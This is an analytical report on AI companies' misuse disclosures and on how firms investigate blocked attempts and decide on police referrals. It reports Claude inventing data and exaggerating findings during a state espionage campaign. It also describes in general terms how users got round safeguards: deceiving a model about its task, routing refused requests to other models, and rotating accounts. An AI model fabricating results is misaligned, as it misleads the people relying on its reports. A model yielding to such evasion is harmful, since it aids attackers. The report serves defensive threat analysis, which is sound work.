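*An update on disrupting deceptive uses of AI* (OpenAI, 2024) reported that OpenAI had disrupted more than 20 operations that year by October. Google (2025) reported in January that attackers were becoming more productive with its Gemini model but had not yet developed novel capabilities. It also reported that their attempts to get round Gemini's safeguards were basic and unsuccessful. Lazzaro (2025) covered these findings in *Google's Gemini is helping hackers work faster but hasn't unlocked new attacks*.

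Google changed its assessment on 5 November 2025, when that month's edition of its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported that attackers had gone beyond using AI for productivity gains and were using new kinds of AI-enabled malware in live operations. Anthropic disclosed the espionage campaign the same month.

Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers misled Claude about the purpose of the work and had it carry out an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical operations, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The attackers relied mostly on freely available tools. Claude hindered them by exaggerating its findings and sometimes inventing data. Anthropic spent ten days mapping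 the operation and banned accounts as it found them. It predicted that the techniques would spread.

Other companies did not immediately report the same change. In February 2026, three months after Anthropic's disclosure, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) stated that state-backed hackers and influence operators had not achieved "breakthrough capabilities". It described experimental malicious software as an early indicator of future operations. By May, Google reported a shift to industrial-scale use. It had also found criminals with a working attack on a previously unknown software flaw. Google believed they had developed the attack with AI, though probably not with Gemini. The criminals planned to use it on a large scale, but Google thinks its discovery may have prevented this, which would make the event a near miss.

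In September 2026 Anthropic reported that the method behind the 2025 espionage campaign had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. Publicly available software now reproduced much of the method. The French-speaking activist, working alone, had gained internal access to at least 14 of 42 targeted organisations.

Reports on influence operations show less of a trend. Anthropic found that most of the material it uncovered drew little or no genuine attention, while OpenAI saw views of posts from a single AI-written batch range from almost none to tens of thousands. OpenAI thinks the popularity of the posting accounts mattered more than the use of AI. Researchers rate these operations on the six-category Breakout Scale, which measures how far content spreads. In October 2026 OpenAI disrupted its first Category 5 operation, a Russian campaign in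 Latin America, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The operators had mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) adds that much of the published research came from local employees who apparently did not know whom they worked for. The amount of misuse a company sees is therefore a poor guide to an operation's reach.

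### How far to trust the companies' accounts

A case appears in these reports only if the company detects it, investigates it and decides to publish it, so the reports are not a representative sample of what attackers do. Anthropic warns that the cases in its September 2026 report are not typical misuse, because it chose the most notable and novel ones. If a company picks the most striking cases each time, its reports can become more alarming even if ordinary misuse stays the same.

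Forrester's *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity's Cynicism Problem* calls AI companies' misuse reports marketing, meant to show customers that the company detected and stopped the abuse. The research firm still defends them, because only AI providers can see this activity and security teams that dismiss the reports may miss real changes. It says security professionals are divided between those who learn from the reports and those who regard them as noise.

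Some critics of the November 2025 report objected that it contained no technical indicators, such as the network addresses an attacker used, which other organisations could look for in their own records. Without these, it was hard for outsiders to confirm either the attack or Claude's share of the work. Anthropic included such indicators in its September 2026 report, so other defenders can check parts of that account, though they still cannot check how many similar cases the company left out.

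The companies' wording is also too loose to serve as a measurement, because "novel", "breakthrough" and "industrial-scale" have no fixed thresholds. In November 2025 Google wrote that attackers were deploying new AI-enabled malicious software, while Joyce, a vice-president at Google Threat Intelligence, described them as experimenting with deploying it. A reader who tracked these phrases might mistake a change in wording for a change in the threat.

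### Whether the early attempts gave usable warning

The early reports were probably right that AI had produced no new kinds of attack. Much the same was still true in September 2026, when Anthropic wrote that none of the cyber operations it described depended on an entirely new technique. But by then attacks required less labour. Some break-ins took only two or three hours, and individual operators were handling dozens of victims at once.

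The "productivity gains" that Google reported in January 2025 were therefore an early sign of the later problem, but the company presented them as less serious than new capabilities. As Forrester points out, attackers rarely need novel methods. Tracking the hours of skilled work an attacker saved would have been a more useful indicator than waiting for a new type of attack.

The early records also had no category for the most important development, a model that carries out an attack with little supervision. Microsoft listed nine ways attackers used language models in 2024, including research, scripting and deceptive messages, and none covered this kind of attack. The 2024 attempts showed that state-backed hackers were interested in AI, but revealed little about what they would do with it or when.

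A more specific warning came in June 2025, when Anthropic found an attacker using Claude in intrusions that people still directed closely. Three months later, it detected an espionage campaign that it called a significant escalation from that case. Three months is enough time to strengthen some filters. But the comparison was made in hindsight, and it leaves out any similar cases from that summer that no escalation followed.

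Anthropic's November 2025 prediction that the method would spread has a better record, because the company made it in advance. Its own investigations supported the prediction ten months later. So did Google's account in May 2026 of a suspected Chinese group using autonomous tools against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. This is good evidence that one well-documented case can warn of what other attackers will do, but weaker evidence about failed attempts, since the espionage campaign had partly succeeded.

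The campaign's failures were also a warning. Anthropic described Claude's false findings as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, but a better model might make fewer such errors, and an attacker could also check the results. One attacker in Anthropic's September 2026 report used software that retested each finding before adding it to a report.

Records of failed attempts are most useful as warnings when they show that the model was not capable enough to complete the task. If a new model completes the same task in pre-release testing, the company knows that people have already tried to use that ability for harm, and it can strengthen its safeguards before they try again.

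## Investigating an attempt that was stopped

A refusal ends a request, but not necessarily the attempt behind it. An investigator who takes up the case has four questions to answer:

1. What did the actor want?
2. What stopped them?
3. What would have come next?
4. Did they give up or move elsewhere?

Investigators can work out which steps remained only after they know the actor's aim. They also need to know what stopped the actor before they can judge whether another model or account would get them past it.

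### A method from computer security

*Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, 2011) argued that companies facing persistent attackers should investigate the attacks their defences stop as well as the break-ins that succeed. Companies had traditionally paid much less attention to the stopped attacks. Hutchins and his colleagues worked for the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin, which some attackers targeted repeatedly, adjusting after each failure.

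Hutchins and colleagues divide an intrusion into seven phases, from choosing a target to stealing data, and call the sequence a kill chain. The attacker has to complete every phase, so a defender can stop the intrusion by blocking any one of them. When a defence stops an attack partway, the analyst reconstructs the earlier phases, which must already have succeeded, and then works out what the later phases would have been. Hutchins and colleagues call this second task synthesis and consider it as important as studying a successful break-in.

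Suppose a filter blocks an email because it recognises the sender's address. The attachment may contain an attack that no other defence would have caught. If nobody examines the attachment, it could get through later from a new address.

The worked example is a series of three malicious emails sent in March 2009. The first went to five people who had received similar emails before, and the second came a day later from the same address. Lockheed Martin's defences stopped both, and its analysts examined them and recorded what they found. The third arrived almost three weeks later with a new sender, new recipients and a different kind of subject, and it exploited a software flaw that neither the defenders nor the software's maker, Microsoft, knew about. The defences still stopped it because the attackers had reused a network address from the second email and a hidden program from the first two.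 Microsoft acknowledged the flaw ten days later and fixed it in May.

The first two failures therefore helped the company stop a more dangerous attempt by the same actor. But this is a single case reported by the defenders, with no comparison to a company that discarded its blocked emails. The method also depends on attackers reusing their tools because new ones are expensive, and AI is making them cheaper. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products recognised its malicious software and rebuilt the software until they no longer did. The group's interest in Ukraine and drone technology was a more consistent clue than its tools.

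Hutchins later helped adapt the approach to a wider range of threats. *Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations* (Nimmo and Hutchins, 2023) divides online operations into phases and is meant to help investigators detect and disrupt them sooner and share what they learn.

An AI company can also work backwards and forwards from the point where it stopped someone, but it has less evidence than analysts investigating a blocked email. Those analysts have the attack itself and can run it safely to see what it does, whereas a blocked request to a chatbot may contain only a question. The earlier steps may have happened in a laboratory or on another company's model, and the later ones exist only in the user's plans. The investigator therefore has to examine what else the account and any linked accounts were doing.

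### The blocked grant application

In May 2026, one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered a virus in ways that could help scientists develop vaccines or could make the virus more dangerous. The application suggested that the scientists were civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute. The classifier had blocked every exchange connected with the request, and many companies would have closed the case at that point. Anthropic investigated because of the combination of subject and institution.

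Investigators linked the request to a platform that gave AI model access to dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its services. Many were virologists with ties to civilian or military institutions. The platform's operator knew that these customers disliked Claude's refusals, and had already arranged to send a competitor's model any request that Claude would refuse.

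This changes the answer to the third question. Together with the platform, the blocked request suggests that another model would take over as soon as Claude refused, rather than that the team would have to write its own grant application, as scientists did before chatbots. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, notes that Anthropic did not name the other model or say whether it answered.

Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks the platform relied on, and informed government authorities and the other AI companies affected. The operator regained access within days. Within weeks it was developing the platform again under new identities, and its customers kept reaching Claude through intermediaries. The operator also changed the platform to send biology requests to more permissive models, using code that Claude largely wrote. The research also continued.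 Anthropic later found Claude giving editorial help with the project's results, and inferred that the work had gone beyond a funding proposal.

The investigation led from one blocked request to a service with dozens of users, whose operator had planned for refusals. The ban did not stop the operator for long, but the company could still use what it had learned to improve its safeguards.

A second biology case involved a less obvious kind of displacement, from stronger models to weaker ones. A researcher spent several weeks and thousands of messages planning risky virus experiments with Claude. Classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models block such work, so the researcher did all of it on the company's weakest ones. Anthropic estimates that the help was mainly clerical and the uplift limited. The safeguard reduced what the researcher could get from Claude, but the researcher kept using it.

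Anthropic described five biology cases, and the subtitle of Gounder's article says that the company blocked "five concerning chats". The classifier stopped everything only in the first case. In another it allowed a complete grant application, and in two more it let most of the work through by design, because it is meant to keep novices away from known biological weapons. An account ban ended those cases, to the extent that they ended. An investigator should therefore establish which of the company's measures stopped the actor, because the repairs needed depend on whether the filter worked.

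### What the scientists wanted

Anthropic does not claim that the scientists in these cases intended harm. In *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Volz quotes Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, as saying Anthropic did not know whether anyone meant to turn the virus research into a weapon. The company chose to be cautious because missing a real weapons project could have severe consequences. It withheld the scientists' names, institutions and countries, partly because identifying them could expose them to harm.

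Outside experts disagree about how much the cases show. Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defence who reviewed the report before publication, told Volz that they were "chilling examples" of state-sponsored biological weapons developers using AI. Gregory Koblentz, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, told Gounder that it was not possible to determine what relationship, if any, the research had to a state weapons programme.

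The published evidence supports Koblentz. He notes that the research concerned germs that already threaten public health in parts of the world, so studying them is not suspicious in itself. Military involvement is not proof either, since the US military also pays for research on diseases that could affect its troops. The efforts to get round Anthropic's access controls could plausibly reflect a wish for secrecy, which can be a sign of a weapons programme, or could come from scientists who want the best tools for their research and careers. Another expert, who asked Gounder not to be named, also thought the cases could involve legitimate researchers who wanted the same help as their American and European counterparts.

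To choose between these explanations, Koblentz would look at the researcher's publications and interests, the institution's affiliations, the source of the funding, and any other evidence that the country has an active weapons programme. Most of this information isn't in the chat records. Anthropic could look some of it up, but outside experts who have only the published report can't, because the report doesn't name anyone.

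An investigator could correctly conclude that a scientist is sincere and still be wrong about what the scientist's project is for. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, a secret Soviet weapons programme that employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed their work was basic or defensive.

Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 distinct research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable dual-use potential, meaning that people could use the results for good or harm. The company did not say how many had this potential. Affiliation alone is a poor reason to suspect a scientist, since most of the research was ordinary even in this group.

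### A weapons test that appears to have failed

Intent was much clearer in a case from northern Yemen, where a group used Claude in place of human software engineers to work on guided weapons. Anthropic does not name the group, but Volz writes that the context points to the Houthis, an Iran-backed militia. The group hid the purpose of its software, and Claude's safeguards blocked many but not all of its requests.

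The group then test-fired a rocket. The test appears to have failed, and within hours the group came back to Claude to work out why. The obstacle that day was an engineering fault rather than a safeguard. A record of the refusals alone would not have shown how far the project had got. The question about the test showed that the group had built something, had somewhere to fire it, and probably meant to try again.

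A model that can diagnose a failed test could give a group the feedback that Aum Shinrikyo lacked in its biological programme. Requests to explain a failure therefore deserve a fast response, perhaps faster than a first question about the same weapon. They still need careful reading, because engineers also ask for such explanations after a test that mostly worked.

Anthropic found no evidence that the group had put a working weapon into service. It banned the accounts and passed on what it knew. But after the ban, the group still had everything it had already built, including simulation tools that ran offline and did not need Claude.

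Something similar happened in Mali, where a consultant used Claude to build a national surveillance system for the state intelligence service. The finished system runs on its owner's computers with its own AI models, and Anthropic acknowledges that closing the consultant's account does not affect it. An early ban would probably have hindered both projects more than a late one. This is a reason to investigate the first blocked requests quickly when the user is building a system that would keep working after a ban.

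### A refused campaign that went ahead

The Chinese campaign against Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, shows how an investigator can check whether a refused plan went ahead. In mid-October 2025, a user with links to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan the campaign. The plan had six elements, including negative comments about Takaichi, complaints from fake foreign residents and anger about American tariffs. ChatGPT refused, and the user stopped sending requests for a while, but returned at the end of the month and asked it to polish a progress report.

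The progress report covered five of the plan's six elements. That showed the user was still working on the project, but not that the report was accurate. OpenAI therefore looked for the campaign on public websites. The report named an unusual hashtag, which investigators found on several platforms from late October, alongside cartoons that made the same accusations against Takaichi. The accounts that posted them were mostly created in the same weeks. In November a more idiomatic version of the hashtag appeared, and one YouTube channel used both versions with the same video.

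An account on X also linked the campaign to the user's other work. It posted the hashtag in November, and in January it insulted a Chinese dissident whom the user's reports described as a target. OpenAI could not confirm everything the user wrote, including a claim that the campaign had approached Japanese influencers. But the rare hashtag, the timing and the matching themes make it very likely that some version of the campaign went ahead without ChatGPT.

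It is less clear whether another model replaced ChatGPT. The user's reports mention experiments with Chinese models on local computers, which OpenAI could not verify. They also mention 300 people working on influence operations in one province, who could have written the plan themselves. Whether the user turned to another model or the campaign never needed one, the refusal delayed the campaign by about two weeks at most.

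The campaign had very little effect. OpenAI found videos with no more than four views and posts that mostly drew no response. According to the user, social media platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts in the first few days. If OpenAI had looked only at these poor results, it might have credited ChatGPT's refusal, but the campaign had already got past that. Later obstacles, including the removals and the lack of an audience, limited the harm.

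### Giving up or moving elsewhere

A user whose attempt is stopped can shift to other requests in the same conversation. In one of Anthropic's surveillance cases, Claude refused to prepare a report for a user linked to Chinese public security, but after further requests it produced guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for police control.

Other actors moved between accounts at the same company. One person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to write fake news. Operators affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba used two large groups of fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. When Anthropic banned the first group, which had nearly 5,000 accounts, the operators quickly moved their traffic to the second. Like the people running the biology platform, they had prepared for a ban.

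Companies have a harder time detecting misusers who move between their services. Anthropic discovered an influence operation in Kenya only after OpenAI told it about a repeat offender on OpenAI's service.

These cases suggest several signs an investigator could look for after a block, though each can mislead.

| What the investigator sees | What it suggests | Why it may mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
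| The account goes quiet | Very little | The actor may be using another account, another model or no AI at all |
| A new account has the same aim and habits | The actor moved | Unrelated people can share a method or an intermediary |
| The account carries on with ordinary work | The actor gave up | The harmful work may be on a separate account |
| The planned result appears in public | The actor carried on | Somebody else may have had the same idea |
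| The user describes further progress | The actor carried on | The user may be exaggerating |

The third sign is weaker than it looks. In a Russian drone project that Anthropic investigated, the group used eight of its nine accounts only for ordinary freelance work, so an investigator who saw only one of those eight would have found nothing to worry about.

The better a company is at noticing people who come back after a refusal, the more safely it can infer that a quiet user has given up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 users each meet a refusal, and half give up while half move elsewhere. If the company notices ten of the 50 who moved, the other 90 users look the same to it, and only 56% of them have given up. If it notices 40 of the 50, then 60 users remain silent, and 83% of them have given up. A company that rarely catches returning users should therefore not treat a quiet account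 as strong evidence that the user gave up.

A ban makes this problem worse, because it removes the account an investigator could otherwise watch. The user behind the campaign against Takaichi could still open ChatGPT two weeks after the refusal, which is how OpenAI learned that the campaign had continued. If the company had banned the user in October, it would probably never have seen the progress report. Whether or not OpenAI left the account open on purpose, a short delay before a ban is worth considering when the model is refusing the dangerous requests and the remaining help is minor. A delay would have been much harder to justify for the group in Yemen, which was getting useful engineering work out of Claude between refusals.

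These cases cannot show how often a blocked actor moves elsewhere, because Anthropic chose its most notable cases, and an actor who loses interest after one refusal is not notable. The published record shows that some blocked actors do move elsewhere, sometimes within days, and that organised groups prepare for this. It provides much less evidence about lone users who ask one dangerous question and are refused, who may well be more common.

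### When an investigation is worth its cost

During an investigation, company staff read conversations that people believed were private. If the investigation leads to a shared platform, staff may read the conversations of dozens of people who had nothing to do with the original request. Legitimate scientists can lose access to a tool they rely on, or come under suspicion because of where they work. In *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, Ortutay (2026) quotes John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, who is uneasy that AI companies have to make value judgements for all of society without democratic oversight.

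OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how an inquiry into some AI-written social media posts led to a much broader Russian operation built around a supposed think tank in Israel. Companies publish successes like this one, but their threat reports leave out investigations that find a confused student or an ordinary laboratory, so readers will tend to overestimate how often investigations uncover a threat. A company could correct this by publishing how many investigations it opened and how many found nothing.

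The potential harm matters most in deciding whether to start an investigation. A blocked request for help with a dangerous virus may justify one even if the odds of a real threat are far lower than a clumsy attempt at a dating scam would require. The investigator also needs some evidence beyond the request that triggered the filter. In the grant case, the subject of the research and its military setting were each compatible with ordinary science, but the combination made it reasonable to look further.

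A looser rule would subject many harmless researchers to investigation. If five of the 35 research efforts in Anthropic's sweep had dual-use potential (five is an invented figure), a company that fully investigated all 35 would also read the work of 30 groups of ordinary scientists. Even the five might not be weapons projects.

Hutchins and colleagues warn that analysts who do not check their indicators may end up applying them to harmless activity. This could happen if investigators turned the biology platform's use of intermediaries, which helped them connect its accounts, into a general filter. Many scientists in countries without access to Claude may use an intermediary for the reasons Koblentz gives, so doing so is poor evidence that an unknown user is dangerous. It is still useful for recognising this operator's return.

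A company can limit the burden of an investigation by working in stages. Staff could first review the flagged exchange and basic account information, and ask a specialist in the field whether the request has an ordinary explanation. They would read more of the user's conversations only if they found a second, independent reason for concern. If the ordinary explanation held up, they would close the case and record why, so that another flag on the same user would not restart the whole process.

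The company also does not need to determine what a user intended before it acts. Anthropic could ban several of the scientists for using Claude from places where it does not offer the service. The company's records should distinguish a ban on those grounds from a finding that somebody was building a weapon, particularly if it may later pass the case to the police.

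## Deciding when to tell the police

A referral is an AI company's decision to pass information about a user to the police. It is a more serious step than a ban, which only takes away a product, because it can bring armed officers to somebody's home. The company has to decide from a conversation, usually without knowing whether the user owns a weapon, what relatives have noticed or what the police have on file. OpenAI faced this decision in June 2025 over a user in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, and did not contact the police. On 10 February 2026 that user killed eight people, five of them students.

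### The Tumbler Ridge account

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, gave the company's account of its decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February. An automated system detected the account in June 2025. Human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police, because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning" of violence. CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* also reports that the company confirmed its staff had considered referring the account to the police.

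The user also had a second ChatGPT account. OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who come back, but the company discovered this account only after the shooter's name became public, and then told the police.

A rule of telling the police only when violence is imminent works badly with an immediate ban, because reviewers have to judge the danger just as the company is about to lose its view of the user's activity. More than seven months passed between the ban and the shooting, so a judgment in June that violence was not imminent may have been accurate. After the ban, OpenAI could notice a growing danger only by detecting the user's return, and it failed to do so.

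Nobody knows whether a referral would have prevented the attack. According to CP24, the authorities had dealt with the shooter several times and had apprehended the shooter under the Mental Health Act more than once, so another report might have changed little. But neither OpenAI nor the police had both the chats and the police file, and two weak signs can be strong evidence together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the odds of a reviewed user being a real attacker are 1 to 20, and that a similar police history is ten times as common among attackers as among other reviewed users. Someone who knew that a reviewed user had such a history would put the odds at 1 to 2.

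### Admissions and allegations

Victims' families filed seven suits against OpenAI in a federal court in California in April 2026. The province of British Columbia and the local school board filed suit there on 21 September. Sharma (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*, counts 38 cases in that court, including 30 more from families, and notes that OpenAI had not yet responded to the substance of any of them. The company argues that the cases should be heard in British Columbia. The table compares what OpenAI has acknowledged with what the province alleges.

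| Point | OpenAI's account | The province's allegation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The review in June 2025 | Staff considered a referral and decided the case did not meet the threshold | Reviewers found a credible risk and recommended telling the police, but the leadership declined |
| The second account | OpenAI did not detect it until after the shooting | OpenAI supplied ChatGPT again to a user it had banned for violent misuse |
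| OpenAI's public policy | The company may refer imminent threats to the police | OpenAI publicly undertook to detect and refer threats, then did so carelessly |

The dispute over the review matters most for other companies. If the reviewers applied the rule correctly, the rule was the problem and OpenAI was right to change it. If executives overruled reviewers who wanted to call the police, loosening the rule would not be enough. The company would also have to decide who may overrule a reviewer and require that person to record the reasons.

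The conversations could settle some of this, but most remain private. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, reports Attorney General Sharma's complaint that OpenAI would not give the logs to the province. Sharma said the province intends to amend its claims once it has them.

A journalist at *Mother Jones* has published some of the messages. Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*, writes that the shooter learned from ChatGPT how to get round its safeguards, according to the journalist. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice*, reports a further claim that the shooter got tactical advice before the attack. If these accounts are right, recording the case simply as a blocked attempt would be misleading, because the user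 got help as well as a ban.

### A more flexible rule

OpenAI changed its criteria some months before the February letter, after consulting experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement. O'Leary explains that a user may pose an imminent risk without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would refer the Tumbler Ridge account to the police if the company discovered it today.

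That statement is hard to evaluate, because OpenAI made it knowing what the user had gone on to do. A better test would be to show reviewers who don't know the outcomes every account the company banned for violence in June 2025, and ask which ones they would refer to the police under the new rule. If they chose 20 accounts, including this one, the rule would look like an improvement that requires little extra work, but if they chose 5,000, OpenAI would have to justify referring them all.

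The new criteria may already have been in force before the shooting, but O'Leary does not mention any review of accounts banned under the old ones. A company that keeps good records of blocked attempts can check old cases against each new rule. If OpenAI had done this, it might have found this account in time.

In the letter, OpenAI also promised the Canadian government a direct point of contact for the police, better detection of returning users, and periodic checks on the thresholds of its automated filters. OpenAI made these commitments voluntarily, after ministers had summoned it to explain itself.

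OpenAI's public wording has also become firmer. At the time of the shooting, OpenAI said on its website that it "may" refer an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. In its April 2026 policy, OpenAI says that it notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk. The risk must still be imminent, but the policy does not require the user to mention a time, so reviewers have to infer urgency from other signs. The policy refers to structured criteria for assessing the risk but does not list them.

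In October 2026, OpenAI announced measures that stop short of a referral to the police. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation when someone is fixating on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times. Since July, OpenAI has alerted parents with a linked account when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence.

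Alerting a parent is a much milder step than telling the police, but it only helps if the alert arrives. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports that testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen parent-linked accounts, and no parent received an alert. This is only indirect evidence about alerts for violence, but it is a reason to test those alerts before relying on them.

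### More than 200 referrals

OpenAI announced on 30 October 2026 that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that this reveals little, because the company gave no figure for an earlier quarter and no number of users or conversations. OpenAI also did not say which countries' police received the referrals, how many concerned threats to specific people, or how many led to arrests.

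OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 794 government requests for user data in the first half of 2026, including 28 emergency requests. If the pace of referrals was similar in the spring, OpenAI contacted the police about urgent dangers more often than governments sent it emergency requests.

In the same six months, OpenAI filed 126,597 reports with the American clearing house for child sexual exploitation, about 300 times as many per month as its police referrals in the third quarter. American law requires companies to report apparent child abuse material that they become aware of, and software can detect copies of known images. There is no similar library of known threats of violence to match against, so somebody has to judge each one.

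OpenAI wrote that its referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, and cited two news reports, one about a cyberstalking case in Florida and the other about a farmer in Brazil. Brazilian police arrested the farmer on 19 June, so OpenAI must have made that referral before the quarter it was describing.

OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months. The first, due in early 2027, will cover the second half of 2026. The reports will include anonymised examples and "relevant data", but Rijo notes that the company has not committed to particular figures, such as referrals by country. A useful report would cover both kinds of mistake. To measure false alarms, OpenAI could publish how many referrals led the police to bring a charge or to find a weapon or someone who needed medical care, and how many led to nothing.

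Missed cases are harder to count. OpenAI would need to know how many of the users it considered referring to the police, but did not, went on to commit violence. The Tumbler Ridge user is one such case. OpenAI could calculate either figure only if the police shared some outcomes, perhaps for a sample of cases in a few countries.

### What three alerts led to

A 36-year-old Brazilian farmer exchanged messages with ChatGPT for nearly two months. The police describe the messages as plans to kill his eight-year-old son, attack other people and then kill himself, according to BBC Mundo's *Le dijo a ChatGPT que quería matar a su hijo*. OpenAI alerted the FBI, which told the Brazilian authorities. InternetUA's *Бразильця заарештували після того, як він розповів ChatGPT, що хоче вбити сина* (2026), a Ukrainian version of the BBC's report, gives the fullest account of what followed.

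The state police received the case three days before the arrest and gave it priority because they understood that the man planned to kill his son by 20 June. They found four bottles of unidentified substances and a noose at his home. The head of the state's cybercrime police, Brenno Andrade, told the BBC that officers had confirmed everything the company reported.

That goes further than the published evidence. The noose suggests that the man was considering suicide, but investigators were still trying to find out whether he had taken any practical step towards killing his son. He had told ChatGPT that he had offered someone money to do it, and investigators did not yet know whether that was true. The police held him for 54 days and released him without charge on 13 August. He has to wear an electronic tag and stay away from his son and the boy's mother. He denies that he meant to harm the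 boy, and his lawyer says he was only talking nonsense to a chatbot.

According to InternetUA, Andrade confirmed that OpenAI had given the police the man's messages but not ChatGPT's replies, and the company would not explain why. Maíra Fernandes, a criminal lawyer, told the BBC that a court would need the whole exchange to judge whether the chatbot had merely reacted to the man or had steered him. A company could easily avoid this problem by including the chatbot's replies in every referral. The replies would sometimes embarrass the company, which is another reason for a court or regulator to insist on them.

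Evidence outside the chat was much stronger in an American case. The Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested* describes a man who told ChatGPT that he would wait for his former girlfriend outside her gym and shoot her if she rejected him. He had bought three guns, sent her photographs of them, and repeatedly called and texted her. OpenAI reported him to the FBI. He later pleaded guilty to three charges, including aggravated stalking, in a deal that kept him out of prison. It is unclear how much OpenAI's report added, because the woman already had plenty of evidence to give the police.

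In April 2026, an elite French police unit arrested a man in Strasbourg who had asked ChatGPT how to get a gun to kill an intelligence agent. According to Particle News' *FBI flag of ChatGPT threat leads to RAID arrest in Strasbourg*, the FBI had alerted the French authorities. Officers found no weapon, and prosecutors dropped the case because he had only asked an AI questions. He had a history of psychiatric problems, and doctors admitted him to hospital against his will. How the FBI learned of the exchange is not public, so OpenAI may not have referred it.

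The Strasbourg alert is hard to call right or wrong. A man who may have needed treatment received it, but a visit from local officers or a doctor might have got him the same help with less danger to everyone. The Brazilian case is uncertain in a more basic way, because when the police arrest someone before he acts, they usually cannot find out whether he would have.

### Where to set the threshold

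A company could refer a user to the police when violence seems imminent, or when the user has given specific details such as a target, a means and a time. It could also do so when smaller warning signs have accumulated, even if the user hasn't stated a plan. The table applies each rule to the four cases, as far as the public facts allow.

| Case | Imminence | Specific details | Accumulated warning signs |
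| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tumbler Ridge, June 2025 | Not met, according to OpenAI | Probably not met | Probably met, since OpenAI would now refer the account |
| The farmer in Brazil | Met, if the police had the right date | A target and a date, with doubtful means | Met by two months of messages |
| The American with three guns | Unclear | A target, a place and weapons | Met by the threats, guns and harassment |
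| The man in Strasbourg | No public sign of it | A type of target but no weapon | Unclear |

Patricia Peck, a professor of digital law, described a standard close to the second rule to the BBC. Peck said a duty to act arises when there is a definite victim, the person has the means to carry out the plan, and the risk is immediate. This standard would limit how many innocent people come to police attention, but it would probably have missed the Tumbler Ridge user, and it favours attackers who keep their plans to themselves.

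The explicitness of a threat is also a poor guide to danger. In Jensen and colleagues' data on extremist plots, getting a weapon was a much worse sign than voicing a threat, so a company should give more weight to credible signs of a weapon than to how graphic a threat is.

Threats still matter, because some people who make them are probably stopped only because somebody reports them. A referral from an AI company is like a tip from an acquaintance, except that the acquaintance has usually met the person. Tips were among the sources that helped foil most of the domestic plots on Dahl's list, but we can't tell from the list how many other tips were useless.

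Threat assessors judge whether someone is moving towards violence, and they try to combine what different people know. A school's threat assessment team might consider a pupil's remarks together with a teacher's worries, a recent crisis at home and access to a gun. Whether someone has made a threat does not settle whether they are dangerous. An AI company sees many remarks and very little else, so it is better placed to notice a possible danger than to decide how serious it is.

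This supports using accumulated signs to choose cases for expert review, but requiring more evidence before a referral to the police. That evidence could be access to a weapon, an identifiable victim, or a user who keeps returning to the same plan over several weeks. A stated date should make a referral more urgent, but its absence should not rule one out.

When a company considers loosening its rule for referring people to the police, it should look at the cases the change would add. Suppose it now refers 200 people, of whom 40 are real attackers, and under a looser rule it would refer 1,000 and catch 50. One in 20 of all referrals would be right, but only ten of the 800 added people, or one in 80, would be attackers. Whether the change is worth making depends largely on what the police do to the other 790.

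### The case against a low threshold

The company cannot control what the police do with a referral. A brief conversation at the door may be acceptable if it could prevent a murder, but 54 days in custody is a serious harm if the man would never have acted. Armed raids can also go wrong. A referral that states what the company does not know, such as whether the user has a weapon, might help the police choose a proportionate response, though they may still assume the worst.

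Finding more cases to refer requires staff to read more private conversations, which reduces users' privacy even if the police visit nobody. Most of these conversations will belong to people who are angry, frightened or writing fiction. As the earlier precision calculation showed, even a very accurate filter flags far more innocent people than attackers. Fernandes warned that routine referrals could allow an investigation of anyone whose words an AI had interpreted in a certain way, and wants safeguards that distinguish a real threat from an outburst, a fantasy or a provocation.

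TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’* quotes OpenAI as saying that it does not refer self-harm cases to the police because these conversations are so private. The distinction between harming oneself and harming others is reasonable in principle but can be hard to apply when someone talks about both, as the Brazilian farmer did.

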